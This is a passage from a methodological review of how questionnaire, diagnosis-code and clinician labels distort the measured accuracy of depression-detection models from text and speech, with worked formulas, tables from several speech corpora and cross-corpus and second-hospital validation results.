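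Many researchers instead recommend whichever cut-off did best in their own sample. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, found that the best cut-off ranged from 3 to 18 across the same 100 studies. To see how much of this spread could be due to chance, they pooled all 44,503 participants and drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes. The best cut-off ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 people and from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000.

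Choosing a cut-off and measuring its accuracy on the same people also overstated sensitivity, by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. The bias practically disappeared when the researchers fixed the cut-off in advance at 8, the best value for their full population, which included data from all three kinds of interview.

The median study among the 100 had 194 participants and 28 cases of depression. A special cut-off recommended for cancer patients, for example, may reflect only sampling noise if it comes from a study of that size. A similar bias affects the development results on DAIC-WOZ.

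### How screening scores inflate prevalence

Köse and colleagues give the formula for the share of people who screen positive:

share positive = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

If 100 of 1,000 people have the diagnosis, a questionnaire with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 flags 85 of them and 135 of the other 900. It labels 220 people (22%) as positive, of whom only 85 (39%) have the diagnosis.

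Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, compared questionnaire scores with diagnoses from the same semi-structured interview in 44 studies. On average, 24.6% of participants scored 10 or more, but only 12.1% had major depression according to the interview. The questionnaire's prevalence estimate was on average 3.8 times the interview's in studies where fewer than 10% of participants had the diagnosis, and 1.3 times where at least 20% had it. The team compares reporting positive screens as prevalence to counting every positive mammogram as breast cancer.

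Raising the cut-off to 14 gave nearly the right prevalence on average, but in a new study the estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 percentage points too low to 15 too high. Even when two methods give similar totals, they may identify different people. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* compared a stricter way of scoring the PHQ-9, based on the diagnostic criteria, with a fully structured interview in 4,483 German adults. The questionnaire classed 2.7% of them as cases and the interview 3.9%, but only 1.5% were cases on both (kappa = 0.43). Fewer than a third of the people identified by at least one method were identified by both.

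The usual accuracy figures may not apply to the general population. In the US survey that Köse and colleagues analysed, 788 of 8,301 people (9.5%) scored 10 or more. With a specificity of 0.85, about 15% would have scored that high even if nobody had been depressed. Specificity must therefore have been higher in this survey than in the pooled studies, which drew largely on medical patients. The 22% and 39% calculated above are best read as figures for a medical setting, and a developer testing a phone app on the public could not assume that they apply.

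These errors can also affect comparisons between countries. *Prevalence and variability of current depressive disorder in 27 European countries* used data from the European Health Interview Survey and defined "current depressive disorder" as a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. It reported rates from 2.58% in the Czech Republic to 10.33% in Iceland. Köse and colleagues cite a later analysis of data from the same survey that accounted for the questionnaire's errors. Its estimates were too imprecise to establish any difference between countries.

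### What else affects a score

Levis and colleagues point out in their prevalence study that symptom questionnaires, unlike diagnostic interviews, do not assess how much the symptoms impair a person's life or whether a physical illness could explain them. Poor sleep, tiredness and loss of appetite add the same points to a PHQ-9 score whether they come from depression, cancer treatment or night shifts.

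Negeri and colleagues found that specificity was typically about 5 points higher in people aged 60 or over, meaning fewer false alarms, even though older people tend to have more illnesses. Illness could still cause false alarms, but the team could not test this directly because 41% of participants had no data on other medical conditions.

Shani and Stade cite evidence that self-report depression scales partly measure anxiety, and that the PHQ-9 has low specificity in specialist mental health clinics. Most people in these clinics who do not have depression have another condition that causes distress. A model that learned to detect distress from being trained on PHQ scores would probably do badly there too, even if it did well on a sample of the general public.

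Some people answer questionnaires carelessly or guardedly, and some tend to agree or disagree with items regardless of their content. Arseniev-Koehler, Mozgai and Scherer (2018), in *What type of happiness are you looking for?*, studied 698 interviews from the larger corpus that includes DAIC-WOZ and found that 27% of participants had scored 0 or 1 on the PHQ-8. They mention an earlier proposal to discard people with such scores on the ground that they give socially desirable answers. But this would remove many correct labels, because very low scores are common among people who are not depressed. In the pooled data that Levis and colleagues used for their cut-off study, at least a quarter of people without major depression scored 0 or 1 on the PHQ-9.

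The interviews are better evidence of a mismatch. One participant said "I can't even fathom happiness" but scored just above the cut-off for mild depression. Another scored close to the maximum but thought their best friend would describe them as happy.

Two equally depressed people should also be equally likely to give each answer on a questionnaire, whatever their sex, age or culture. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Chinese American people tended to express depression through physical symptoms and white people through feelings. If so, the questions about tiredness and low mood would not mean the same thing in both groups. *Psychometric properties of the Swedish version of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* used Rasch analysis, which can test for such differences because it models each answer from the person's overall severity and the question's difficulty.

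Evidence on total scores is fairly reassuring. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (Tonge and Adams, 2026) cites studies in which the PHQ-9 performed similarly across racial and ethnic groups. Negeri and colleagues found that specificity was typically 3 percentage points higher for men than for women. The best cut-off was 9 for men and 11 for women, but using these instead of 10 would have raised combined accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. However, similar overall accuracy does not show that each question works the same way across groups, because differences on two questions can cancel out. If women reported more tiredness than equally depressed men and no other question offset this, a model trained on the totals could learn to rate women's voices as more depressed.

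### Severity as a score instead of a class

Shani and Stade recommend predicting severity on a continuous scale. They cite evidence that daily functioning worsens steadily as symptoms increase, with some impairment even below the diagnostic threshold. They also cite evidence that statistical tests for natural categories usually find a continuum. Levis and colleagues note in their prevalence study that no PHQ-9 cut-off is known to mark the point where impairment begins.

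Dividing people into two classes also weakens the measured relationship between severity and other variables. Suppose a speech measure has a correlation of 0.40 with severity. If severity is normally distributed, splitting people at the median lowers the correlation to about 0.32, and separating the top 10% from everyone else lowers it to about 0.23. A study that used the median split would need over 50% more people to detect the relationship than one that used the severity scores. PHQ scores are skewed towards zero, so the exact loss would differ.

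A clinic can decide whom to assess further by applying its own cut-off to a predicted score, and it can change the cut-off if staffing or priorities change. The need to make that decision is the main argument for using two classes instead, but a model trained only on "depressed" and "not depressed" cannot recover the distinctions that its labels left out.

A harder objection is that the total score is a crude measure of severity. The night-shift worker scored 12 without low mood or loss of interest. Someone with constant low mood, loss of interest, feelings of worthlessness and suicidal thoughts would also score 12. A model trained to predict the total learns to treat both as equally depressed. Shani and Stade suggest analysing individual symptoms, which would distinguish these two people, though answers to single questions are generally less reliable than the total.

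### How label errors change a model's measured accuracy

Suppose a model detects the interview diagnosis perfectly, and its developer tests it on the 1,000 people described above, using their PHQ-9 labels as the ground truth. The model flags the 100 people with the diagnosis, but the questionnaire labels 220 people as positive, including only 85 of those 100. The model's measured sensitivity is therefore 85 / 220, or about 0.39, and its specificity is 765 / 780, or 0.98. Its accuracy is 0.85 because the 150 errors in the labels are counted as the model's errors. Its AUC is 0.68.

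If 30% of people had the diagnosis, the questionnaire would label 360 of 1,000 people as positive, and 255 of these would have the diagnosis. The model's measured sensitivity would rise to 0.71 and its AUC to 0.82, although neither the model nor the questionnaire had changed.

For a general formula, let *p* be the prevalence of the diagnosis, and let *a* and *b* be the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity. Its positive predictive value (PPV) and its negative predictive value (NPV, the share of unflagged people who do not have the diagnosis) are then:

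PPV = *ap* / [*ap* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)]

NPV = *b*(1 − *p*) / [*b*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*]

Let *s* and *t* be the model's true sensitivity and specificity for the diagnosis. Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that among people with the diagnosis, and separately among people without it, the model is no more likely to be wrong about someone when the questionnaire is. Then:

measured sensitivity = PPV × *s* + (1 − PPV) × (1 − *t*)

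measured specificity = NPV × *t* + (1 − NPV) × (1 − *s*)

The first formula has two parts because some people who screen positive have the diagnosis and others don't. The model flags those with the diagnosis at rate *s* and the others at its false-positive rate. The table applies the formulas to the perfect model and to one with a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.80.

| Model | Prevalence | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Measured accuracy |
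|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Perfect | 30% | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 / 0.80 | 10% | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 / 0.80 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

At 10% prevalence, the weaker model has a higher measured sensitivity than the perfect one because it happens to flag some of the same people the questionnaire wrongly flags. A team that compared the two models on sensitivity alone would choose the weaker one.

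*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives formulas for running such calculations in reverse, from the measured figures to the true ones. The estimated number of true cases is (people screened × specificity − people who screened negative) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where sensitivity and specificity are the questionnaire's. In the first example, this gives (850 − 780) / 0.70 = 100, which is correct.

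*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reviews three older correction methods. All three require that researchers know the reference standard's sensitivity and specificity, and that its errors are independent of the new test's. The first condition can easily fail. For example, with the usual value of 0.85 for both sensitivity and specificity, Sherwin's formula gives an impossible count of about minus 650 people with depression in the US survey.

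Clinical interviews are also imperfect, since clinicians sometimes disagree about a diagnosis. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* found that when a test and its reference standard both depend on unreliable expert readings, the measured sensitivity and specificity are too low. The size of the error depends on prevalence and on the experts' agreement, measured by kappa.

For continuous scores, random error weakens correlations. Classical test theory gives:

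measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the label × reliability of the model's output)

If the true correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.70, the measured correlation is about 0.45. The formula accounts only for random error, not for a questionnaire that consistently measures something else, such as anxiety.

### When the model and the label share errors

For many depression models, it is doubtful that the model's errors are independent of errors in the questionnaire labels. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* notes that this assumption often fails when a classifier and its reference standard draw on the same process. Both then tend to be wrong on the same cases, which can make accuracy look too high. If the night-shift worker, who is not depressed, talks about her poor sleep and a text model flags her, the model makes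 the same error as the questionnaire, and the error is counted as a correct answer. A model that reproduced the questionnaire's labels exactly would have a measured accuracy of 1.00, but its accuracy against the clinical diagnosis would be the same as the questionnaire's, 0.85.

In a less extreme case, the model has a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, and 100 of 1,000 people are again diagnosed. If its errors are independent of the questionnaire's, it flags 27 of the 135 people whom the questionnaire wrongly labelled as positive, and its measured accuracy is 0.71. Now suppose that it responds to the same complaints as the questionnaire, so that it flags 108 of those 135 people and only 72 of the 765 correctly labelled as negative, and that the 80 diagnosed people it finds all screened positive too. Its measured accuracy rises to 0.90, although its accuracy for the diagnosis is still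 0.80.

The questionnaire's accuracy gives a rough check on published results. If 30% of people screen positive, as in DAIC-WOZ, and the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85, a model that always identified the diagnosis correctly would have an expected macro-F1 of about 0.80 against the questionnaire labels. Burdisso and colleagues reached 0.90 on the development interviews. Chance could explain the difference in a set of 35 people, but a model that consistently beat 0.80 would have to be predicting questionnaire scores from something other than the diagnosis.

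Shared errors can also distort comparisons between models. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, a flawed reference standard had a limited effect on the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests unless only one of the tests shared the standard's errors. Text and audio models may well differ in this way, since in Ishikawa and Duke's test, symptom descriptions changed the text model's output but barely affected the audio model's. Part of a text model's lead over an audio model on PHQ labels could therefore come from sharing the questionnaire's errors.

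### Diagnosis codes in health records

Developers who work with health records can use the diagnosis codes that clinicians enter, often for billing, instead of questionnaires. Tonge and Adams cite a review of 19 studies that used machine learning to predict or diagnose depression from such records. Most of the studies relied on codes, antidepressant prescriptions or both, and only one used self-report.

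A diagnosis code records what a clinician decided and entered, and the assessment behind it may be much less thorough than a diagnostic interview. Lin, Martin and colleagues, who studied hospital patients in Calgary, describe codes as having low sensitivity for depression. The number of patients identified also depends on which codes a team counts. *Same Concept, Different Cohort* applied ten code-based definitions of depression to insurance claims and identified between 87 and 110 million patients, depending on the definition.

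Tonge and Adams tested what happens when only the label changes. They used the records of 644,387 adults in a US network of community health centres, taking each person's first visit with a valid PHQ-9 score. Of these patients, 43% scored 10 or more, but only 19% had a code for a depressive disorder. The researchers trained three decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no splits. Their inputs included age, sex, race, blood pressure, chronic conditions and social circumstances. The first tree used diagnosis codes as labels, the second used PHQ-9 scores and the third required both.

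| Label | Share labelled depressed | AUC on test data | Sensitivity | Five strongest predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | 18.9% | 0.63 | 0.33 | Anxiety diagnosis, White race, unmarried, smoking, female |
| PHQ-9 of 26 or 27 | 1.3% | 0.62 | 0.28 | Younger age, anxiety diagnosis, unmarried, systolic and diastolic blood pressure |
| Both | About 0.6% | 0.63 | 0.30 | Younger age, anxiety diagnosis, unmarried, no hypertension, heterosexual |

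In cross-validation, the three models had AUCs of 0.64, 0.62 and 0.64. All were only modestly better than guessing, and the differences between them are too small to favour any label.

Tonge and Adams also used an unusual PHQ-9 label. They wanted near-certain cases, so they counted only scores of 26 or 27 out of 27. The roughly 271,000 patients who scored between 10 and 25 seem to have counted as not depressed, because the second tree's positive predictive value of 3% fits a test set in which just over 1% of people were cases. The tree thus had to separate people who scored 26 from people who scored 25. When the researchers lowered the cut-off to 20, the tree's sensitivity rose to 0.49. The experiment therefore compares a common label with a very rare one, as well as clinicians' diagnoses with patients' answers.

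The predictors changed more than the accuracy did. Having an anxiety diagnosis and being unmarried were among the top five predictors for every label, but White race was among them only for diagnosis codes. The tree trained on those codes may have partly learned whom doctors tend to diagnose. Tonge and Adams cite studies in which doctors were less likely to diagnose or address mental health problems in Black patients than in White patients. In one experiment with simulated patients, doctors were less certain of the diagnosis when the patient was Black, although the cases were otherwise identical. The records cannot show how much of the pattern comes from such bias and how much from real differences in depression or in who seeks help.

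### Missed diagnoses and the case for self-report

Tonge and Adams also cite a study of more than 2,000 primary care patients in which doctors had diagnosed depression in 37.7% of those with high PHQ-9 scores. This figure alone doesn't show that doctors often fail to recognise depression. If 10% of patients have depression, only about 39% of those who score 10 or more have it, so a doctor who never made a mistake would diagnose about 39% of them. The meta-analysis mentioned earlier, in which general practitioners recognised about half of cases, does suggest that they often miss it.

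The records study provides stronger evidence, because only 44.5% of patients who scored 26 or 27 had a depression code. A score of 26 requires eight of the nine symptoms "nearly every day" and the other on more than half the days, so few of these patients can be borderline cases. Some may have had another diagnosis, such as bipolar disorder, and some doctors may have entered the code at a different visit. A few patients may have scored 27 by ticking the last column throughout without reading the questions. These explanations probably do not account for all the patients without a code.

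Tonge and Adams conclude that a model is not trustworthy if it ignores what patients report. They argue that a high score without a diagnostic code may reflect distress that the clinician missed or did not record, and that a model trained on codes would learn to miss the same people. This is a good reason to use self-report when the aim is to find undiagnosed people who are suffering. A questionnaire measures reported distress more directly than a code does, so a positive screen without a diagnosis is not an error when that distress is the target.

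That defence does not apply to claims about major depression. Distress caused by debt, bereavement or night shifts is real, but it may call for different help, and a questionnaire score does not show the cause. A developer who wants to make both claims could interview a random part of the test sample, much as Köse and colleagues recommend for population surveys, and report separately how well the model predicts the questionnaire score and the diagnosis.

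## Speech datasets labelled by clinicians

Some teams avoid questionnaire labels by recording people whom clinicians have diagnosed. In *MODMA dataset*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2020) argue that the ground truth "has to be set by professional doctors" because self-rating scales are less comprehensive. Mao, Wu and Chen (2023) reviewed 99 language studies in *A systematic review on automated clinical depression diagnosis*. Only two relied on a clinician's diagnosis, while 77 used self-report scales and the other 20 did not report how they had identified depression.

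Speech researchers have more clinician-labelled data to work with. Five corpora come up often in recent work, one Italian (ANDROIDS) and four Chinese.

| Corpus | Patients | Controls | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-MIND | 86 | 83 | Joint interview by two senior psychiatrists, DSM-5 |
| MODMA (speech part) | 23 | 29 | Psychiatrist's diagnosis, MINI interview (DSM-IV), PHQ-9 of 5 or more |
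| CMDC | 26 | 52 | Clinical diagnosis, with HAMD and PHQ-9 scores |
| ANDROIDS | 64 | 54 | Psychiatrists' diagnoses, DSM-5 |
| PDCH | 62 people in all, divided by score | – | HAMD score from a consultation |

### Who made the diagnosis, and of whom

C-MIND has the most thorough labelling procedure. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of Clinical Depression Assessment*, recruited volunteers through announcements in the psychiatric department of a university hospital. A chief psychiatrist and an associate chief psychiatrist, each with over ten years' experience, interviewed every participant face to face, including the controls, so few controls are likely to have had undetected depression. Participants also completed eight other instruments, including the HAMD, but the label uses only the psychiatrists' diagnosis. The two psychiatrists reached that diagnosis together,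 so the corpus has no data on how often they would have disagreed working separately.

At least one psychiatrist diagnosed each patient in MODMA, and the patient then had to meet the criteria for major depression on the MINI, the short scripted interview described earlier. *Help-seeking during 1-year follow-up in Chinese patients diagnosed with type 2 diabetes* cites a validation study in which 84.3% of the Chinese patients who met the MINI's criteria for major depression had the disorder. The share should be higher in MODMA, because a psychiatrist had already diagnosed the patients. Patients also needed a PHQ-9 score of at least 5, a low threshold, so someone who scored 7 could count as depressed in MODMA but would not in DAIC-WOZ.

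Cai and colleagues recruited their controls with posters and excluded anyone with a personal or family history of mental disorder. Many people in the general population have such a history, so these controls are healthier than the people a screening tool would be used on.

The Chinese Multimodal Depression Corpus (CMDC) contains semi-structured interviews with 78 people. Zou (2022) writes in *Chinese Multimodal Depression Corpus* that the interviews were designed to support screening and assessment of major depression in China. Chen and colleagues list the corpus's labels as a clinical diagnosis and scores on the HAMD and the PHQ-9, so researchers can compare all three for the same person.

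In ANDROIDS, "depressed" covers more than major depression. Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli report in *The Androids Corpus* that psychiatrists used the DSM-5 to diagnose the 64 patients. The stated diagnosis was major depressive disorder for 22 of them and bipolar disorder for another 15, who were either in a depressive phase or had depression as their latest episode. The rest had reactive depression (8), "endo-reactive" depression (7), anxiety-depressive disorder (5), persistent depressive disorder (1) or no specific diagnosis on record (6). Some of these, such as reactive depression, are not DSM-5 categories. Tao and colleagues regard the variety as a strength because it covers more forms of depression. It also means that a model trained on ANDROIDS learns a wider category than one trained on C-MIND, including bipolar disorder, which doctors treat differently from major depression.

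The ANDROIDS controls were people who had never had mental health problems. Tao and colleagues found them by word of mouth, matched them to the patients on age, gender and education, and therefore concluded that differences in speech depend mostly on the illness. But the interviews lasted 199 seconds on average with patients and 268 with controls. The researchers call this difference statistically insignificant, although the averages and standard deviations they report give a *t* of about 5, which is too large to attribute to chance. The time outside participants' own turns averaged 22 seconds for patients and 60 for controls. The interviewers apparently talked more, or left longer gaps, with controls, which may help explain how models could classify participants from the interviewers' words alone.

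### Clinicians who score a scale

The PDCH label is a score on the 17-item HAMD, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for depression. Ishikawa and Duke tried 8, 17 and 24. Cut-offs also differ between other studies. *Using deeply time-series semantics to assess depressive symptoms* treats scores of 8 to 17 as mild depression, 18 to 24 as moderate and anything higher as severe. In *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia*, a psychiatrist's rating of 8 or more counts as "current depression", while the diabetes study counts depressive symptoms as present only when the score is more than 17. A patient with a score of 12 would be depressed in the alexithymia study but not in the diabetes study, even if the same psychiatrist had done both ratings.

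A low cut-off also reintroduces the errors that a clinician's label was meant to remove. The HAMD has three insomnia items, worth up to two points each, and separate items on appetite and tiredness. The night-shift worker could score 8 from these items alone.

Clinicians sometimes use the PHQ-9 as their scale. In *MF-GCN*, Rahman, Deb and colleagues (2025) present what they call a gold standard dataset of 103 people in Bangladesh. A psychiatrist first talked to participants at length to look for possible disorders. Two more psychiatrists then examined those with any sign of depression, using the PHQ-9 "as the primary tool" to produce the final score. The three classes are scores up to 4, 5 to 15, and above 15. The psychiatrists may well have explained questions and noticed careless answers, which would improve on a form filled in alone. But the label is still a symptom total, so it does not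 record whether the psychiatrists thought the symptoms came from depression or from something else.

Two features of this dataset matter more than the psychiatrists' seniority. The webcam filmed participants while they answered the PHQ-9, so a model that analyses their faces is using footage of them giving the answers that make up the label. Severity also differed by sex, with a median score of 6 for men and 17 for women. Rahman and colleagues found that voices were higher-pitched in the more severe groups and suggest that tension in the vocal folds could be why. If their pitch values use the standard unit of the software they name, the average rose from about 142 hertz in the least severe group to 203 in the most severe, roughly the difference between a typical man's voice and a typical woman's. A model could therefore perform well on these recordings partly by distinguishing women from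 men.

### How often two clinicians agree

A diagnosis is a gold standard only if a second clinician would usually make the same one. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, Regier and colleagues (2013) had two clinicians interview the same patient separately, from four hours to two weeks apart. The clinicians' agreement on major depressive disorder had a kappa of 0.28.

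A kappa of 0.28 is low. Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. They would agree on 58 patients by chance alone, and on about 70 with a kappa of 0.28. Only 15 patients would be diagnosed by both, so each clinician would disagree with half of the other's depression diagnoses.

Structured questioning considerably improves agreement between clinicians. *The Collaborative Longitudinal Personality Disorders Study* (Zanarini et al., 2000) used the SCID, a semi-structured diagnostic interview. Kappa for major depression was 0.80 when two raters scored the same interview and 0.61 when a second interviewer saw the patient at least a week later. In the example above, both clinicians would diagnose depression in 26 patients with a kappa of 0.80 and in 22 with a kappa of 0.61.

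Reported agreement on the HAMD can be even higher. In *Gender differences in the association between body mass index and recent suicide*, two psychiatrists trained together before the study and then kept their agreement on total scores above 0.8.

These figures differ because the studies had different sources of disagreement. Raters who score the same interview hear the same answers, so they can disagree only in judgement. A second interview produces new answers, and the patient may have improved, got worse or remembered something else. In the field trials, clinicians also chose their own questions. All the patients in those trials were attending psychiatric clinics, where clinicians usually have to distinguish depression from post-traumatic stress, anxiety or bipolar disorder rather than from good health.

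The HAMD agreement figure reflects an easier task. If one rater gives a patient 15 and another gives 17, their agreement counts as high because the scale runs to about 50, but a cut-off of 17 would turn their scores into opposite labels. Raters using the HAMD also do not have to decide what caused the symptoms.

Reliability also depends on how much the people in a sample differ. *The associations between depressive symptoms, functional impairment, and quality of life* reports that the HAMD's internal consistency, the degree to which its items rise and fall together, was 0.615 when patients entered the study and 0.834 four weeks later. The items had not changed, but the patients probably differed more in severity by then, because all had been fairly ill at the start and some recovered faster than others.

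The labels in these speech corpora are probably quite reliable, but partly because the teams left out the people about whom clinicians disagree. Two psychiatrists would disagree much less often about whether someone is an established patient or a volunteer with no symptoms, so a kappa of 0.28 for clinic patients does not mean that half the diagnoses in C-MIND are wrong.

An interview by a clinician is still the best available reference standard for claims about diagnosis, because it covers impairment and other causes of the symptoms. "Gold standard" is a fair name for it in that sense, but the term describes the accuracy of a careful semi-structured interview much better than that of an ordinary consultation.

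### Why models do better against clinicians' labels

Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, pooled 15 models from 11 studies and measured each model's performance by the correlation (*r*) between its predictions and the labels. The pooled *r* was 0.688 for the eight models that used clinicians' diagnoses and 0.500 for the seven that used the PHQ-9, a statistically significant difference (*P* = 0.03). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the label has a decisive influence on performance.

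The clinicians' labels may be more reliable, which could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. By the formula given earlier, a model's measured correlation is proportional to the square root of the label's reliability. For reliability to explain the whole gap, the questionnaire labels would have to be only (0.500 / 0.688)² = 53% as reliable as the clinicians' labels, which is hard to believe given how much clinicians themselves disagree. The questionnaire's consistent errors, such as counting anxiety as depression, need not lower the correlation, because a model scored against the PHQ-9 can make the same errors.

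The spectrum effect can produce a gap of this size even if the labels are perfect. Suppose a model flags 90% of people with severe depression, 60% of people with mild depression, 40% of people distressed for other reasons and 10% of healthy people. One team tests it on severe cases and healthy volunteers, while another tests it on 100 people who come to a clinic.

| Group | Share flagged | First team: people (flagged) | Second team: people (flagged) |
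|---|---|---|---|
| Severe depression | 90% | 50 (45) | 20 (18) |
| Mild depression | 60% | 0 | 30 (18) |
| Distress without depression | 40% | 0 | 30 (12) |
| Healthy | 10% | 50 (5) | 20 (2) |
| **Sensitivity** | | **0.90** | **0.72** |
| **Specificity** | | **0.90** | **0.72** |

The model and the quality of the labels are identical in the two tests. To put the results on the scale of the meta-analysis, let OR be the odds ratio, which is [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]. A standard conversion is then:

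*d* = ln(OR) × √3 / π

*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4)

The first team's result converts to an *r* of 0.77 and the second team's to 0.46. This difference is larger than the one between clinicians' labels and questionnaires.

Clinician-labelled studies tend to resemble the first team's, often recruiting patients in one place and healthy people in another. A questionnaire study can instead take anyone who comes, including borderline cases, and divide them at a cut-off score. In six of the eight clinician-labelled models, between 50% and 55% of participants were depressed, which suggests that the researchers aimed for two groups of similar size. Zhang and colleagues found no link between this percentage and performance, but the percentage is only an indirect sign of the spectrum effect, since a study can have equal groups and still include mild cases.

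The two sets of studies also differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the labels. Seven of the eight clinician-labelled models worked on transcribed speech, while all seven questionnaire models worked on written text such as messages, diaries or social media posts. Five of the eight also used deep learning, against one of the seven, and deep models did much better overall (0.731 against 0.486). Among the nine simpler models, the formula above gives an average *r* of about 0.54 for the three with clinicians' labels and 0.45 for the six with questionnaire labels. That is half the original gap, though this is a rough comparison of very few models.

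Researchers can reduce the spectrum effect by recording people with other conditions. *Differential Mental Disorder Detection with Psychology-Inspired Multimodal Stimuli* (2026) describes a dataset of 67 people with depression, 112 with anxiety, 49 with schizophrenia and 700 healthy people, in which licensed psychologists confirmed the diagnoses. Because most of these people are healthy, a model that wrongly flagged half the people with anxiety or schizophrenia as depressed, but no healthy people, would still have a specificity of 0.91. A team using such a dataset would need to report false alarms separately for each group.

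### High scores that rest on a few hundred people

A September 2026 review, *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues), excluded every result that relied on self-report alone, which ruled out DAIC-WOZ. It accepted diagnostic interviews, and also validated scales if a clinician had administered them. A PHQ-9 score obtained by a psychiatrist, as in Bangladesh, might therefore have met the review's rule on labels.

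The review selected 34 studies from 2,463 search records. These studies contained 37 evaluations of a model on a dataset. The median AUC was 0.861 among the 16 evaluations that reported one. The median sample was 118 people, and 13 evaluations had fewer than 100. Of the 37 evaluations, 23 used Chinese-language data. Thirteen of the 37 used MODMA, CMDC or ANDROIDS, so about a third of the evidence comes from the same 248 speakers.

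Only 12 evaluations (32%) included external validation, and three took place in an ordinary clinical or community setting. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues also excluded 32 evaluations because the same speakers may have appeared in both the training and test data. Their strict rule on labels removed one source of error, but most of the remaining results measure only how well a model performs on people recruited in the same way as those in its training data.

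Chen and colleagues' best model using one task and one type of signal reached a macro-F1 of 0.94 on C-MIND, from the sound of people describing pictures. But this was the highest of more than a hundred results, and the test set had only about 34 people, a fifth of the 169 in total. Models using interview transcripts scored far lower, between 0.46 and 0.65, whereas in E-DAIC text is usually the stronger signal. This may be because C-MIND's questions are about things such as a favourite food or something that made the participant angry, which give people less reason to describe symptoms.

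### What happened when models met another corpus

In Probe C of their audit, Ishikawa and Duke rebuilt two published systems that scored very highly on their home corpora. The CMDC system turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, estimates a probability of depression from it and averages the probabilities for each person. Its F1 was about 0.95 and its AUC 0.98. The ANDROIDS system combines a model of the sound with a model of the words and had a macro-F1 of 0.955. Ishikawa and Duke then applied both systems to other corpora without further training or adjustment.

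| System | Tested on | People | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC, text | MODMA | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| CMDC, text | PDCH, HAMD of 8 or more | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| CMDC, text | PDCH, HAMD of 17 or more | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| CMDC, text | PDCH, HAMD of 24 or more | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| CMDC, text | E-DAIC | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| ANDROIDS, audio | CMDC | 78 | 0.647 | 0.768 |
| ANDROIDS, text | CMDC | 78 | 0.400 | 0.288 |
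| ANDROIDS, combined | CMDC | 78 | 0.400 | 0.630 |
| ANDROIDS, combined | MODMA | 36 | 0.265 | 0.425 |
| ANDROIDS, combined | PDCH | 62 | 0.503 | 0.520 |
| ANDROIDS, combined | E-DAIC | 275 | 0.238 | 0.524 |

Several of the macro-F1 scores are what a system would get by giving everyone the same answer. Calling all 275 people in E-DAIC depressed gives 0.238, and calling all 78 people in CMDC healthy gives 0.400. The CMDC system's three PDCH scores would also result from calling all 62 people healthy, if 53, 27 and 12 of them reached the three cut-offs. The systems' outputs had apparently shifted so far in the new recordings that nearly everyone fell on one side of the decision threshold.

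A hospital could correct such a shift by choosing a new threshold using data from some of its own patients, but the AUCs suggest this would help very little in most of these tests. Even the AUC of 0.672 on MODMA comes from only 36 people, and its margin of error extends to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Language explains part of the failure. The ANDROIDS text model builds on software for judging sentiment in Italian, so its results on Chinese and English transcripts are weak evidence about text models in general. But the CMDC system failed on MODMA and PDCH, which are also Chinese. These corpora used different questions, and their labels meant different things. CMDC compares patients with controls, whereas most of the 62 people in PDCH seem to have scored at least 8 on the HAMD, so with the higher cut-offs the system has to separate more severe from less severe depression.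 The spectrum effect would lower its score there even if it had learned real signs of depression.

The main exception is the ANDROIDS audio model, which reached an AUC of 0.768 on CMDC, a dataset in a language absent from its training data. This suggests that the two datasets share some vocal signs of depression, or some differences in how patients and controls were recorded. The model's AUC was close to chance on MODMA (0.482) and E-DAIC (0.518).

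### A speech test at a second hospital

*Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (Menne, Dörr and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models at a second hospital, using the same language and task as at the first. German speakers followed recorded instructions on a tablet to tell one positive and one negative story from their lives. At both sites, trained psychologists and psychiatrists made the diagnoses under the DSM-5. In earlier work at Aachen, a speech model had separated 44 patients from 52 controls with an AUC of 0.93. The team trained new models on the Aachen recordings and tested them on 20 patients and 19 controls in Oldenburg. For comparison, they tested the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II), a self-report scale.

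| Input | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Speech, adjusted for age and education | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Age, sex and years of education | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| BDI-II | 0.82 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| BDI-II and speech | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

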